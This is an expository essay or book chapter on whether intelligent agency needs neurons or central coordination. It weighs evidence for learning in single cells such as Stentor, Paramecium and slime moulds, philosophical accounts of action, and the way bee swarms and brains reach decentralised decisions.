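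Foresight still depends on the accuracy of the agent's model, and the theorem allows large relative errors for rare events. If an event follows a certain action 1 per cent of the time, the bound on the error in that probability is about 0.015 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101. This is larger than the probability itself, so a very capable agent could still treat the event as impossible. If the event is deadly, an inherited reflex may protect an animal better than its own foresight, because some of its ancestors' relatives will have met the danger and died of it.

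## Does an intelligent agent need a nervous system?

Inherited reflexes don't require neurons, since *E. coli* has several such reflexes but no neurons. Learning is a harder case. Psychologists have studied it mostly in animals with nervous systems, and neuroscientists usually explain it by changes in synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. If learning required synapses, every creature without them would be what Dennett calls a Darwinian creature, limited to the responses it was born with.

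People who say that an agent needs a nervous system may mean different things. Some make neurons part of the definition of an agent, so that nothing without them could qualify, whatever it did. Others mean that a large body can't move as a unit unless neurons coordinate it. A weaker claim is that other cells can do what neurons do, only more slowly. We can't learn much about large bodies from experiments on single cells, but we can use them to test the usual reason for putting neurons in the definition, which is that only neurons make behaviour flexible enough to count as agency.

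### Learning to ignore a tap

The best evidence of learning without neurons comes from *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism about a millimetre long. It anchors itself by its narrow end and feeds through the wide one. When something jolts it, it contracts into a ball, which protects it but also stops it from feeding. If the jolts continue and do no harm, it stops contracting. This weakening response to a repeated harmless stimulus is called habituation. Fatigue doesn't explain it, because the cell still contracts when jolted harder.

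A group at Harvard measured this in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*. Their device tapped a dish of cells 60 times, at intervals of one, two or three minutes, then another 60 times after a rest of one to five hours. With 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of timings, this gave 144,000 records of whether a cell contracted. After the rest, the cells responded nearly as often as they had at the start, but they stopped responding sooner than the first time.

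A single fading memory can't easily explain that. If the taps left only one trace and it had faded completely, the cell would be back in its original state and would learn at its original speed. If the trace had only partly faded, the cell would start from a lower level of response, so the researchers compared how fast cells were learning at the same level of response in each series. They concluded that a second, slower memory must affect how quickly the first one forms. The paper has been publicly reviewed at the journal eLife but not yet revised. The basic effect is better established, because David Wood reported it in 1969 and Deepa Rajan and Wallace Marshall replicated it in 2025.

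In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) looked for the chemistry behind habituation. They gave the cells cycloheximide and puromycin, two drugs that stop a cell from making new proteins. Such drugs tend to impair lasting memories in animals, but they made *Stentor* habituate faster, so the cell must store the memory in molecules it already has. In *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, Gadye describes a role for calcium signals and for CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins and that neurons also use to strengthen synapses.

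UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) takes the shared machinery as a sign that learning may be a fundamental feature of life. This goes further than the experiment supports. Calcium and phosphate tags do many jobs in nearly every complex cell, so finding them in *Stentor* doesn't show that *Stentor* and neurons inherited a way of learning from a common ancestor. The drug result also differs from results in animals. Still, the experiment shows how a cell could remember a tap without synapses.

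The slime mould *Physarum* habituates too. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, it can learn to ignore chemicals it normally avoids, and a cell that has learned this can pass the habituation on to another by fusing with it. When the chemical is salt, the memory may consist partly of sodium the cell has absorbed.

### Learning that one thing goes with another

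Habituation involves only one stimulus. In associative learning, an organism changes its response to one stimulus because it has encountered that stimulus with another, as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that preceded food. Many biologists accept that single cells can habituate but not that they can learn by association.

Part of the reason is that other effects can look like learning. A strong shock can make an organism react more to everything, including the signal that came before the shock, whether or not it has connected the two. Researchers check for this by giving another group the same signals and shocks at unrelated times. Training may also change the dish rather than the organism, a problem that has complicated the best-known experiments in the field for seventy years.

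The psychologist Beatrice Gelber published the first of these studies in 1952, as a graduate student at Indiana University. She worked with *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled organism that swims and eats bacteria. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a small pool of the cells for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria on every third dip. When she later dipped a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before the training. Cells that had been exposed only to a clean wire showed no such change.

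Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) retell and defend Gelber's work in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*. Gelber later found that the cells still responded three hours after training if she had spaced it out, but not if she had crammed it together. In later experiments the effect lasted up to 12 hours. Many animals, including bees and people, also remember better after spaced training.

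Her main critic, Donald Jensen, argued that the cells had learned nothing and were gathering where the wire had left bacteria. He sampled the fluid after training and found many more bacteria near the wire than far from it. Gelber answered that she stirred the fluid between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her procedure and got her result, but it disappeared when they stirred the fluid vigorously before the final test.

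Gershman and colleagues suggest that stirring may have undone the learning. Animals learn to respond to a signal only if food is more likely with the signal than without it:

P(food | signal) > P(food | no signal)

Stirring spread bacteria everywhere, so the cells could no longer use the wire to find food. This could explain the result, but one stir seems too little. In the rat experiments that established the rule, the animals received many extra shocks without the signal, whereas Katz and Deterline stirred only once, after training. James McConnell, a psychologist who studied learning in flatworms, raised a simpler objection. He pointed out that even a well-trained rat might refuse to run its maze just after being shaken, and nobody had checked how stirring affects a *Paramecium*.

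Gelber found that trained cells didn't gather at the wire in the dark, and concluded that they were responding to the sight of it. But as *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* explains, Katz and Deterline got the effect when they ran the whole experiment in the dark, including the training, so their cells can't have learned to recognise the wire by sight. Jensen's explanation, that leftover bacteria attracted the cells, doesn't fit Gelber's result either, because bacteria should attract cells in the dark as well as in the light.

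Other researchers have replicated Gelber's observation but have not confirmed her explanation. Samuel Gershman and colleagues think she "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning, which seems too generous. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* gives leftover bacteria as the likely cause, which is the more common view. Moving trained cells gently into fresh fluid and offering them a new wire could help resolve the disagreement. In The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?*, Gershman said that the idea of unicellular creatures learning "still doesn't go down well" among some *Paramecium* biologists.

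A later experiment undermined another old result. Several researchers had put *Paramecium* or *Stentor* in a narrow vertical tube and found that the cells got faster at escaping from the bottom, apparently because they had learned that swimming down let them out. In 1994 Hinkle and Wood put the exit at the top, and the *Stentor* cells still swam down more and more often, so they weren't learning how to get out.

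In 1979 Todd Hennessey and colleagues trained *Paramecium* to avoid a vibration by pairing it with an electric shock. Reviewers disagree about whether the experiment ruled out other explanations. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says that the cells might only have become more sensitive in general. Gershman and colleagues say that the experiment included cells that received vibrations and shocks at unrelated times, and that these cells didn't learn to avoid the vibration. If so, this is better evidence of learning than Gelber's, because no leftover food could have affected the result.

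The largest recent body of positive results comes from amoebas. An electric field normally makes *Amoeba proteus* crawl towards the negative electrode. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* describes applying the field while a chemical attractant drew the cells towards the positive electrode. Afterwards, many cells crawled towards the positive electrode in the field alone, and continued to do so for 44 minutes on average. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* extended the result to three species and more than 2,000 cells. The sample is large, but both studies come from the same laboratory, and an independent replication would be stronger evidence than a larger sample.

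### The new *Stentor* experiment

In 2026 Gershman's group reported a simpler experiment in a preprint, *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*, by Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers let a few dozen cells settle in dishes for several hours, then gave them a weak tap, which made only some of them contract, followed one second later by a strong tap. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about how long a cell takes to stretch out again. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, before the strong one arrived. The response then gradually faded.

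Unlike Gelber's design, this one can't leave food in the dish, which is an advantage. The rise is also the opposite of what habituation to the weak tap would produce. The later decline may be due to habituation, as the cells come to treat both taps as harmless.

But strong stimuli can produce the same rise and fall without any association. Animals that receive a series of them often become more responsive at first and less responsive later. Testing for association therefore requires a comparison with cells that receive the same weak and strong taps without the one-second pairing. Refractor's report mentions no such comparison, and the preprint had not gone through peer review when Refractor covered it. Gershman said the result surprised him because earlier evidence from other single-celled organisms was controversial. The experiment is promising, and other laboratories could repeat it cheaply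 because *Stentor* is easy to keep and the stimulus is a tap.

Even a solid result would not show that *Stentor* passes Kenton and colleagues' test, which requires that a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A cell that habituates would presumably do so whether or not contracting protected it, because habituation depends only on the taps. In Pavlov's kind of learning, too, the food arrives whatever the dog does. Passing the test requires learning from the results of one's own actions, which psychologists call operant conditioning. Of these kinds of learning, it has the weakest evidence in single cells. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming in Paramecium* notes that few attempts to show operant conditioning in protozoa have met the standards of animal research.

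### Peas and flatworms

Monica Gagliano and colleagues claimed in 2016 that pea plants can learn by association. They grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes, where a breeze from a fan came before light from either the same arm or the opposite one. After three days of training, they turned on only the fan, and the seedlings tended to grow towards the arm where they had been trained to expect light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, had their growth judged by someone who didn't know how each had been trained, and found no such effect. Gagliano and colleagues disputed whether his conditions matched theirs, but for now there is no good reason to believe that peas learn by association.

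Experiments on animals with brains can also fail to replicate. Planarian flatworms have small brains, and in the 1950s they were famous for learning. Psychologists reported that planarians learned to contract at a light that had repeatedly preceded a shock. McConnell later claimed that untrained worms could acquire the memory by eating trained ones, but careful replications failed to support this.

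*Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) describes unsuccessful attempts to get even the basic conditioning to work in two species, using old and new versions of the light-and-shock procedure. The researchers then tried ultraviolet light, which should mean more to the worms because they have ultraviolet sensors all over their bodies. In one experiment they paired weak ultraviolet light with a shock for 18 worms of the species used historically. Learning should have increased the worms' responses to the light from one block of training to the next, but responses changed by an average of −0.07 per block (95 per cent confidence interval −0.22 to +0.08). At the top of that range, a worm would have gained about a third of a response between the first block and the fifth. Pairing white light with intense ultraviolet didn't work either.

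This doesn't show that planarians can't learn, and other procedures may work better. But if the same result had come from a single-celled organism, many readers would have put it down to the lack of a brain. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how the single-celled *Stentor roeseli* responds to repeated irritation by bending away, then reversing the beat of its cilia, then contracting, and finally letting go of its anchor. Most biologists stopped believing this after a later attempt to reproduce it failed, although that attempt had used a different species of *Stentor*. When Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena tested *S. roeseli* in 2019, they saw the sequence Jennings had described.

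### A slime mould chooses between two arms

An agent can sometimes choose well without the kind of learning Pavlov studied. In the two-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces two slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. A gambler who keeps trying both spends coins on the worse machine, but one who settles too early may pick the wrong one. Psychologists and biologists have given versions of this problem to people, pigeons, fish and bumblebees.

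In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave the slime mould *Physarum* a choice between two strips, or arms. Each arm was 31 millimetres long and made of one-millimetre blocks, some containing oats and the rest plain jelly. The researchers placed a piece of slime mould between the arms. The first block on each arm always contained oats, so that the cell would start exploring both. The slime mould crept outwards over about two days, and the researchers counted the arm whose end it reached first as its choice.

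When the two arms were equally good, the slime moulds, which had enough material to cover both, showed no preference. When one arm had eight evenly spaced oat blocks and the other four, the vast majority chose the richer arm. They also did well when the researchers scattered the oat blocks at random, so that a cell might by chance meet several plain blocks in a row on the better side. In the hardest version, both arms had eight oat blocks, but one had twice as much oat in total, with the strength of each block varying from 1 to 8 per cent. Counting blocks wouldn't help, but the slime moulds could take account of how rich the food was as well as how often they found it.

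Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible rules with the slime moulds' movements. The best fit was a rule they call "relative successes". If A_R and A_L are the numbers of oat blocks that the cell has found on the right and left, each plus one, then the probability that it moves right next is

P(right) = A_R / (A_R + A_L)

Suppose a slime mould has found food in three of the ten blocks it explored on the right and in one of the two it explored on the left. The rules give quite different predictions for this case.

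| Rule | Chance of moving right |
|---|---|
| Go where you have found the most food | 100% |
| Go where a larger share of blocks had food | 0% |
| Relative successes | 67% |
| Choose in proportion to the share of blocks with food | 40% |

(The shares also include one imaginary oat block and one imaginary plain block on each side, so that a single lucky find doesn't count for too much.)

The relative successes rule isn't ideal. It favours the right arm here partly because the cell has spent more time there, even though the left has had a higher success rate so far. An ideal gambler would also consider how much it could still learn from each arm. But the rule performs well for how little it requires, and it never rules out the arm with fewer successes, so the cell keeps some chance of discovering a mistake.

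Keeping track of food finds may not require much memory. A slime mould that has crept over three oat blocks could still be touching all three, so its current contact with food might reflect the number found without the cell having to remember each one. Parts of the cell that touch food pulse faster than the rest, which helps to draw the body towards them. Reid and colleagues also considered whether the cells were simply smelling the next block. They designed the strips to limit the spread of food chemicals and included smell among the ten rules they compared. The smell rule fitted less well than the one based on relative successes.

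The bandit result comes from a single study, but Latty and Beekman had already shown that slime moulds compare options. They found that a slime mould's choice between two foods can depend on what else is available, as people's choices often do. This makes it doubtful that slime moulds are rational agents in Okasha's sense, but it doesn't make them less intelligent as agents.

The slime mould *Physarum* also does somewhat better than *Stentor* on the causal test. The researchers randomly chose which side was richer, and the cells moved to that side. *E. coli* likewise reverses direction when the gradient is reversed, but it can't stop pursuing a chemical that turns out to be useless. Testing whether *Physarum* can would require offering it something that seemed like food but didn't feed it.

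### Is this what psychologists mean by learning?

Researchers in basal cognition study memory, learning and decision-making in organisms with very simple nervous systems or none. They start from problems all living things must solve, such as finding food and avoiding harm, and treat brains as one solution among several. Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken proposed one of the field's clearer criteria in *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (2006). They identify minimal cognition with sensorimotor coordination, in which an organism uses what it senses to change its relation to its surroundings, usually by moving. Chemotaxis in *E. coli* meets this criterion, but switching on the genes for digesting lactose doesn't, because it only adjusts the cell's internal chemistry to the available food.

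This criterion also accommodates *E. coli* swimming towards methylaspartate, which was a problem for Barandiaran and colleagues. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it important that the system for sensing and moving works partly independently of metabolism. A cell that could respond only to food it was already digesting could not look for more.

Critics reply that words such as "learning" mean less when biologists apply them to cells. Jensen complained that Gelber borrowed ideas like reinforcement from the study of rats and dogs, and so overestimated what a *Paramecium* could sense and do. He preferred to compare it to an earthworm that comes upon rich soil by accident, but earthworms can learn. The philosopher Fred Adams objects more generally in *Cognition Wars* (2018). He argues that bacteria and plants process information, but that a system is cognitive only if the meaning of its internal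 states affects what it does, and he sees no evidence of this in bacteria or plants.

Whether the cells learn depends partly on how we define learning, and Gershman and colleagues set out the options. If learning is a change in the strength of synapses, single cells can't do it by definition. If it is any lasting, adaptive change in behaviour that results from experience, habituation clearly counts, but growing up might count too. A third definition is extracting information from experience and storing it for later use. This leaves open where the information is stored, which could be in a molecule or a synapse.

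Researchers already apply the behavioural definition to very different systems. *Training Ecosystems* (2026) looks for learning in whole ecosystems. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues gave human cells, some of them originally from a kidney, pulses of chemicals that imitate the signals a neuron receives during learning. Four spaced pulses switched on a memory-related gene more strongly, and for longer, than a single pulse of the same total length. Gelber reported the same advantage of spacing, but the kidney cells weren't doing anything with what they had "learned", so the experiment is evidence about a component of memory rather than about an agent.

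The critics' strongest argument is that animals with brains can learn a far wider range of associations than single cells can. A rat can learn to associate almost any stimulus it can detect with almost any outcome that matters to it. It can also learn that a tone followed by a light means food when neither does alone, and can use one learned signal to learn another. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call this unlimited associative learning and think it requires a brain. They also propose it as a marker of consciousness, but researchers can test for the ability without settling whether it is one. No single cell has come close to this range. Even if every positive result in *Paramecium*, *Amoeba* and *Stentor* held up, each would show only that a cell can connect one particular pair of stimuli.

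*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including that of any neural network. But a reaction in a cell shares its fluid with thousands of others, so each separate signal needs molecules that don't react with the wrong partners. A brain can use the same few chemicals for billions of separate signals because it releases them at particular synapses. This would explain why a rat can learn as many associations as it needs, while a single cell learns a handful at most.

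### Building neurons into the definition

None of this can refute someone who simply defines an agent as something with a nervous system. But a *Stentor* that stops reacting to harmless taps is doing what a sea slug does when it stops withdrawing its gill, and it benefits in much the same way. Calling only the slug an intelligent agent would distinguish the two by what they are made of rather than by what they do.

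The boundary between neurons and other cells is also less sharp than one might expect. Gershman and colleagues list molecules involved in animal memory that *Paramecium* and its relatives also have, and many components of synapses evolved in organisms without a nervous system. An evolutionary biologist would have trouble identifying exactly which cell was the first neuron, and it would be strange if agency had begun at that point.

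A better reason for a high threshold is that agents need a certain kind of control over what they do, which only animals with fairly complex brains have. The psychologist Michael Tomasello takes this view in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). For him, an agent pursues goals, attends to what matters for those goals, and decides whether to act or hold back. He thinks such agency began with early vertebrates, and uses lizards as a living model of them. He doesn't count simpler creatures as agents because, although they are active, they respond to stimuli without making decisions of their own.

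This threshold excludes many animals with nervous systems. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and can learn to associate a smell or a temperature with food, yet Tomasello does not count creatures like it as agents. So neurons are not sufficient for agency in his sense. They are necessary only if nothing else can provide the right kind of control, and he would need a separate argument to show that.

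When irritated, *Stentor roeseli* bends, reverses, contracts and lets go. This looks like a series of attempts, in which the cell tries something more drastic when milder measures fail. But Dexter and colleagues also found that its choice between contracting and letting go was consistent with the toss of a fair coin. Such a choice may be a good way to deal with an irritant, but it is hard to call it a decision in Tomasello's sense. The slime mould comes closer, because it weighs what it has found on each side. Tomasello's threshold marks a real difference, but he is describing a richer kind of agent than Okasha's intelligent agent, and the two can use the word "agent" differently without disagreeing about any organism.

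### Moving a large body

The claim that large bodies need neurons is about physics and doesn't depend on how we define an agent. A molecule drifting at random takes a time of roughly

t = x² / 2D

to cover a distance x, where D measures how quickly it spreads. For a small molecule in a cell, D is around 500 square micrometres per second. Ten times the distance therefore takes a hundred times as long. An electrical impulse in a nerve travels at a steady speed, which *Structure and function of the nervous system in the stem of the siphonophore Nanomia septata* puts at about 33 centimetres per second in a drifting relative of the jellyfish.

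| Distance | Drifting molecule | Nerve impulse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 10 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 1 mm | 17 minutes | 3 milliseconds |
| 1 cm | 28 hours | 30 milliseconds |

*E. coli* is so small that molecules can carry signals across the cell quickly enough by diffusion. In an animal a centimetre long, diffusion would be far too slow to coordinate the muscles in time to catch food or escape predators.

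In *What Nervous Systems Do* (2013), Keijzer, van Duijn and Pamela Lyon argue that the first nervous systems served to coordinate contractions across a sheet of muscle. They call this the "skin brain thesis". Most accounts instead treat a nervous system as a link that carries information from the sense organs and commands to the muscles. Tiny animals can swim by beating their cilia, but cilia can't drive a large body quickly. Muscle can, if thousands of cells contract in the right pattern. Nerve cells running through the sheet could create such patterns even before the animal had eyes or anything else to guide it.

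*Nanomia*, which swims with a row of pulsing bells attached to a common stem, shows what this kind of coordination involves. When researchers stimulated the stem to produce a single impulse, no bell contracted, but a similar stimulus that produced two impulses in quick succession made the nearest bell contract. The nerves in the stem therefore do more than activate every bell quickly, because the number of impulses affects whether a bell contracts.

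Argyris Arnellos and Alvaro Moreno argue in *Multicellular Agency* (2015) that cells can act together without forming an agent. In *Volvox*, a hollow ball of green cells, each surface cell responds to light by itself, and the ball turns towards the light as a result. They hold that a many-celled body acts as one agent only if the processes that build and maintain it are integrated with those that move it, so that the body regulates its movement as a whole. In animals, they argue, the nervous system makes this possible.

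This is a serious argument for bodies like ours, but it doesn't apply to every large organism. A slime mould can spread over a whole dish and still regulate its movement well enough to choose between two arms. It avoids the problem of scale by pumping its contents through tubes, which is much faster than diffusion, and by moving at most a few centimetres an hour. Arnellos and Moreno could fairly reply that a slime mould is a single cell, however big, so there is no group of cells for a nervous system to unite. But then their condition applies to bodies made of many cells rather than to large bodies in general.

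### Are neurons only faster?

Other cells can also send electrical signals, so speed alone doesn't explain what neurons add. *Stentor* has no neurons, yet it contracts along its whole length in about a hundredth of a second. Glass sponges also lack neurons, but an electrical impulse that spreads through their tissue at about a quarter of a centimetre per second makes them stop pumping water. In some jellyfish, ordinary skin cells pass on impulses about as fast as a simple nerve net does.

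A Venus flytrap can even count. Its trap usually closes only if an insect touches the hairs inside it twice within about half a minute, much as the bell of *Nanomia* contracts only after two impulses. The trap snaps shut in a fraction of a second but takes many hours to reopen, and closing is almost the only quick movement the plant can make.

These signals spread to every connected cell, so the whole sheet gets the same message. A neuron can carry a signal past thousands of cells and deliver it to a few chosen ones, which lets an animal bend one leg while it straightens another, then do the opposite a moment later. Neurons therefore add more than speed, at least for animals that move in varied ways. As far as anyone knows, every living thing on Earth that combines a large body with quick, varied movement has neurons. This is strong evidence about what evolution has managed to build out of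 cells, but it doesn't show that an agent has to be large, quick or made of cells.

These advantages take a lot of energy. *Engineering Basal Cognition* suggests that brains evolved despite this because stored information about the past lets an animal predict what is coming, and neurons made that storage reliable. Gershman and colleagues are less sure that storage is neurons' main strength. They cite an estimate that computing with nerve impulses takes about ten trillion times as much energy as computing with molecules inside a cell.

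If a puff of air to the eye regularly follows a signal, an animal learns to blink just before the puff is due. Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum, control the timing of the blink, and experiments suggest that each one learns the interval by itself, without relying on changes in its synapses. Many neuroscientists still think that synapses store most memories and that molecules inside the cell only help synapses change. But if the timing is stored inside a Purkinje cell, the rest of the nervous system's role in this case is to carry information about the signal and the puff to the cell, and the cell's response to the eyelid.

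## Does an intelligent agent need central coordination?

If a single Purkinje cell stores the timing of a blink, it isn't obvious whether the blink is the animal's action or just something one of its cells does to its eyelid. Some philosophers think a movement is an agent's own only if it comes from the agent's centre. On that view, a swarm of bees isn't an agent, however well it chooses, because no part of it is in charge.

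### Whose movement is it?

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt criticised the usual view that an action is a movement with the right kind of mental cause, such as an intention. In a standard example of the difficulty with this view, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought makes him so nervous that his grip loosens. His wish caused the movement he wanted, but he didn't let go on purpose. Frankfurt concluded that we should ask whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens, and not only what came before it.

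For Frankfurt, guided behaviour has a purpose and would adjust to compensate if something pushed it off course, even if nothing ever does. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but she is still guiding the car if she would brake or steer when something went wrong.

Our pupils meet this condition too. They widen as the light fades and narrow again if it returns, but we don't think of widening our pupils as something we do. Frankfurt therefore added that the guidance must belong to the agent and not just to a local process in the agent's body, but he left unclear what distinguishes the two. Butterfill, in *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, adds that a web also guides the legs of the spider walking on it, so "guidance" alone can't pick out an agent.

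Frankfurt insisted that the answer must work for spiders. Like Dretske's rat, a spider can move itself or be moved by somebody else, and Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast as in people. Spiders presumably have no intentions, so intentions can't explain the contrast. Butterfill considers the most promising objection to be that the two contrasts only look alike. But even if this objection succeeds, the spider's case still needs an explanation that doesn't mention intentions.

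In the philosopher Tyler Burge's account of primitive agency, which he means to cover even single cells, an action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its "central behavioral capacities". When a paramecium turns its whole body so that its mouth faces food, Burge counts that as its action. He doesn't count the widening of its gullet, because it involves only part of the organism. Shivering and coughing involve the whole animal, but Burge classes them as passive because peripheral systems normally produce them without central involvement.

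Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* offers the most detailed proposal about what such a centre might be. A monkey looking for berries guides its attention from bush to bush, but a bright object that suddenly appears captures its attention involuntarily. Buehler argues that the executive system is at work in the search but contributes nothing when the bright object captures attention. Psychologists infer the existence of this system from how people and monkeys perform on tests. In *Explicating agency*, Buehler credits it with four abilities: switching between tasks, keeping relevant information in mind, allocating mental resources, and suppressing distractions.

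Buehler makes a firm claim only about visual attention in primates. He also conjectures that every agent has some central structure that unifies its abilities, though he allows that this structure needn't be psychological. That allowance makes the conjecture hard to test, because if anything that unifies an agent's abilities counts as its centre, a swarm that acts as a unit has a centre too.

### Looking for the centre of a cell

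In *Agency in the Natural World*, Pollon (2019) looks for something in a cell that could play the part Burge describes. The nucleus seems the obvious candidate, but it regulates nearly everything the cell does, including processes Burge doesn't count as actions. It also doesn't control swimming from moment to moment. In many algae, light sensors let charged particles into the cell, and these change the beat of the hairs that propel it. The membrane and the cell's internal scaffolding plausibly control this swimming, but they don't directly control cell division, and they are also involved in digestion.

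Burge's account has a similar problem with animals that have brains. He identifies their central processes, roughly, with those that the central nervous system controls, but the brain also controls shivering and coughing, which the account should exclude. Counting only the cerebral hemispheres as central would exclude them. Pollon objects that these hemispheres work largely through representations, so the revised account would no longer cover a paramecium, as Burge's account was meant to.

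"Central" might still describe a role, though these arguments show that it can't describe a place, at least in a cell. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent at the same time, and the cells responded to whichever had the stronger effect. The receptors for different chemicals act on the same enzyme, CheA, so opposing signals partly cancel before they reach the motors, and the cell does one thing or the other. We could call CheA the centre because the signals meet there, but it doesn't direct the cell any more than a thermostat's metal strip directs the heating.

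Pollon's account of basic agency fits this experiment well. He calls an organism's behaviour "utopic" if it takes the organism towards the best overall place for it, given several features of its surroundings that may pull it in different directions. To behave this way, the organism must combine the influences on it, but no single part has to do this for all the others.

A jellyfish has nerves but no brain. In a moon jelly, eight small sense organs around the edge of the bell each contain a pacemaker. The pacemaker that fires first makes the whole bell contract and resets the others, so control can pass from one side of the animal to the other between beats. In the 1870s George Romanes found that a jellyfish kept swimming after he cut away all but one of these organs, and that the bell generally stopped contracting when he removed the last one.

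Box jellyfish can learn without a central brain. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put them in a tank with grey stripes that looked like distant mangrove roots. The animals bumped into the wall at first, but within a few minutes they turned away in time far more often. The researchers then trained an isolated sense organ by pairing the sight of a bar with a weak electric pulse, and it began to produce the signals that make the animal turn. The learning therefore takes place in one of several similar sense organs, none of which is the animal's brain.

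Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, defines coordination as the regulation of a system's parts, and of the whole, in light of signals from inside and outside, which doesn't require a centre. He describes three stages in early animals. At first, unspecialised cells coordinate with one another. Then certain cells, such as neurons, specialise in coordinating the others, and finally these specialised cells form tissues and organs. On this account, animals coordinated their cells before they had a centre, and the centre later improved that coordination.

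### How a swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony splits in spring, the old queen leaves with several thousand workers. They hang in a cluster near the hive while several hundred of the oldest bees look for a new home. The queen takes no part in choosing it.

A scout that finds a promising hole in a tree flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The angle of the dance shows the direction of the site, and the length of each waggle run shows how far away it is. The better the site, the more times she repeats the dance. Bees that follow the dance inspect the hole themselves before they dance for it. A scout dances less after each visit, so support for a poor site soon fades unless new scouts keep joining.

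Scouts can also make one another stop dancing. Seeley et al. (2011) filmed bees butting dancers with their heads while giving a vibration of about a fifth of a second, known as a stop signal. Researchers already knew that foragers use this signal against dances for dangerous food sources. A single signal rarely ends a dance, but several make the dancer more likely to quit. In three swarms, the signals clustered near the ends of dances, even long ones, which suggests that the signals ended the dances.

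The researchers then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, and recorded who signalled to whom.

| | Stop signals from the other box's scouts | Stop signals from the same box's scouts |
|---|---|---|
| While the swarm was choosing | 213 | 24 |
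| After it had chosen | 185 | 210 |

Before the swarm chose a box, scouts from each box gave stop signals mostly to dancers for the other. Afterwards they gave them to dancers for either box, about in proportion to the number of scouts from each, which probably helped to bring all the scouts back to the swarm for the flight. In two other swarms with only one box to consider, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the choice, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. Few swarms were tested, and nobody knows how a bee recognises a dancer for the other site, but the difference is large.

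The contest ends when enough scouts, usually a few dozen, are present at one site. They return to the swarm and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm leaves. No bee has to compare the two sites or count the dances. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* describes how each bee acts on local information and exchanges signals with only a few neighbours.

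### Why the stop signals matter

*A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* divides the choice into four processes: scouts discover a site, abandon it, recruit others to it, and inhibit supporters of its rivals. For two equally good sites, with shares x₁ and x₂ of the scouts committed to them, the model is

dx₁/dt = γu − αx₁ + ρux₁ − σx₁x₂

dx₂/dt = γu − αx₂ + ρux₂ − σx₁x₂

where u is the share still uncommitted. The rates of discovery, abandonment, recruitment and inhibition are γ, α, ρ and σ. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in site 1's lead:

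d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (ρu − α)(x₁ − x₂)

A small lead therefore grows only if ρu is greater than α. The stop signals cancel out of this equation because they remove the same number of bees from each side. They return those bees to the uncommitted pool, where the side with more recruiters can attract more of them.

Suppose γ is 0.05, α is 0.2 and ρ is 1. Without stop signals, the scouts settle with 41 per cent at each site and 18 per cent uncommitted. Because the uncommitted share, 0.18, is less than α, any lead shrinks and the tie persists. If σ is 1, a tie would leave 42 per cent uncommitted. This share is greater than α, so a chance lead of a few bees grows until one site has 79 per cent of the scouts and the other has 1 per cent.

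If each scout stopped dancers for either site, including her own, the lead would shrink again no matter how often she signalled. Seeley et al. found the same in their fuller model. Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports that the model colony deadlocked both when the researchers left out the stop signals and when they made them indiscriminate.

Deadlock would be a serious problem for a real swarm. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, the colony decides when the bees committed to one site reach a quorum. With 41 per cent committed to each site, a quorum above that level would keep the swarm from ever leaving, and one below it might let both groups signal takeoff. In the 1950s the biologist Martin Lindauer watched a swarm take off while its scouts were still divided. It was pulled in two directions in the air and had to settle again.

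### The same contest in a brain

Psychologists and neuroscientists had already described decisions in brains in much the same way. In a common experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, most of which move at random, and looks left or right to report which way the rest are going. Some neurons fire faster as the evidence for left builds up, others as the evidence for right does, and the monkey tends to respond when one group reaches a certain level. Marius Usher and James McClelland modelled such a choice in 2001. Leaving out random noise, their equations for the activity of two groups are

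dy₁/dt = I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂

dy₂/dt = I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁

Here I₁ and I₂ are the incoming evidence, k is the rate at which each group's activity leaks away, and w is how strongly each group inhibits the other. Subtracting again gives

d(y₁ − y₂)/dt = (I₁ − I₂) − (k − w)(y₁ − y₂)

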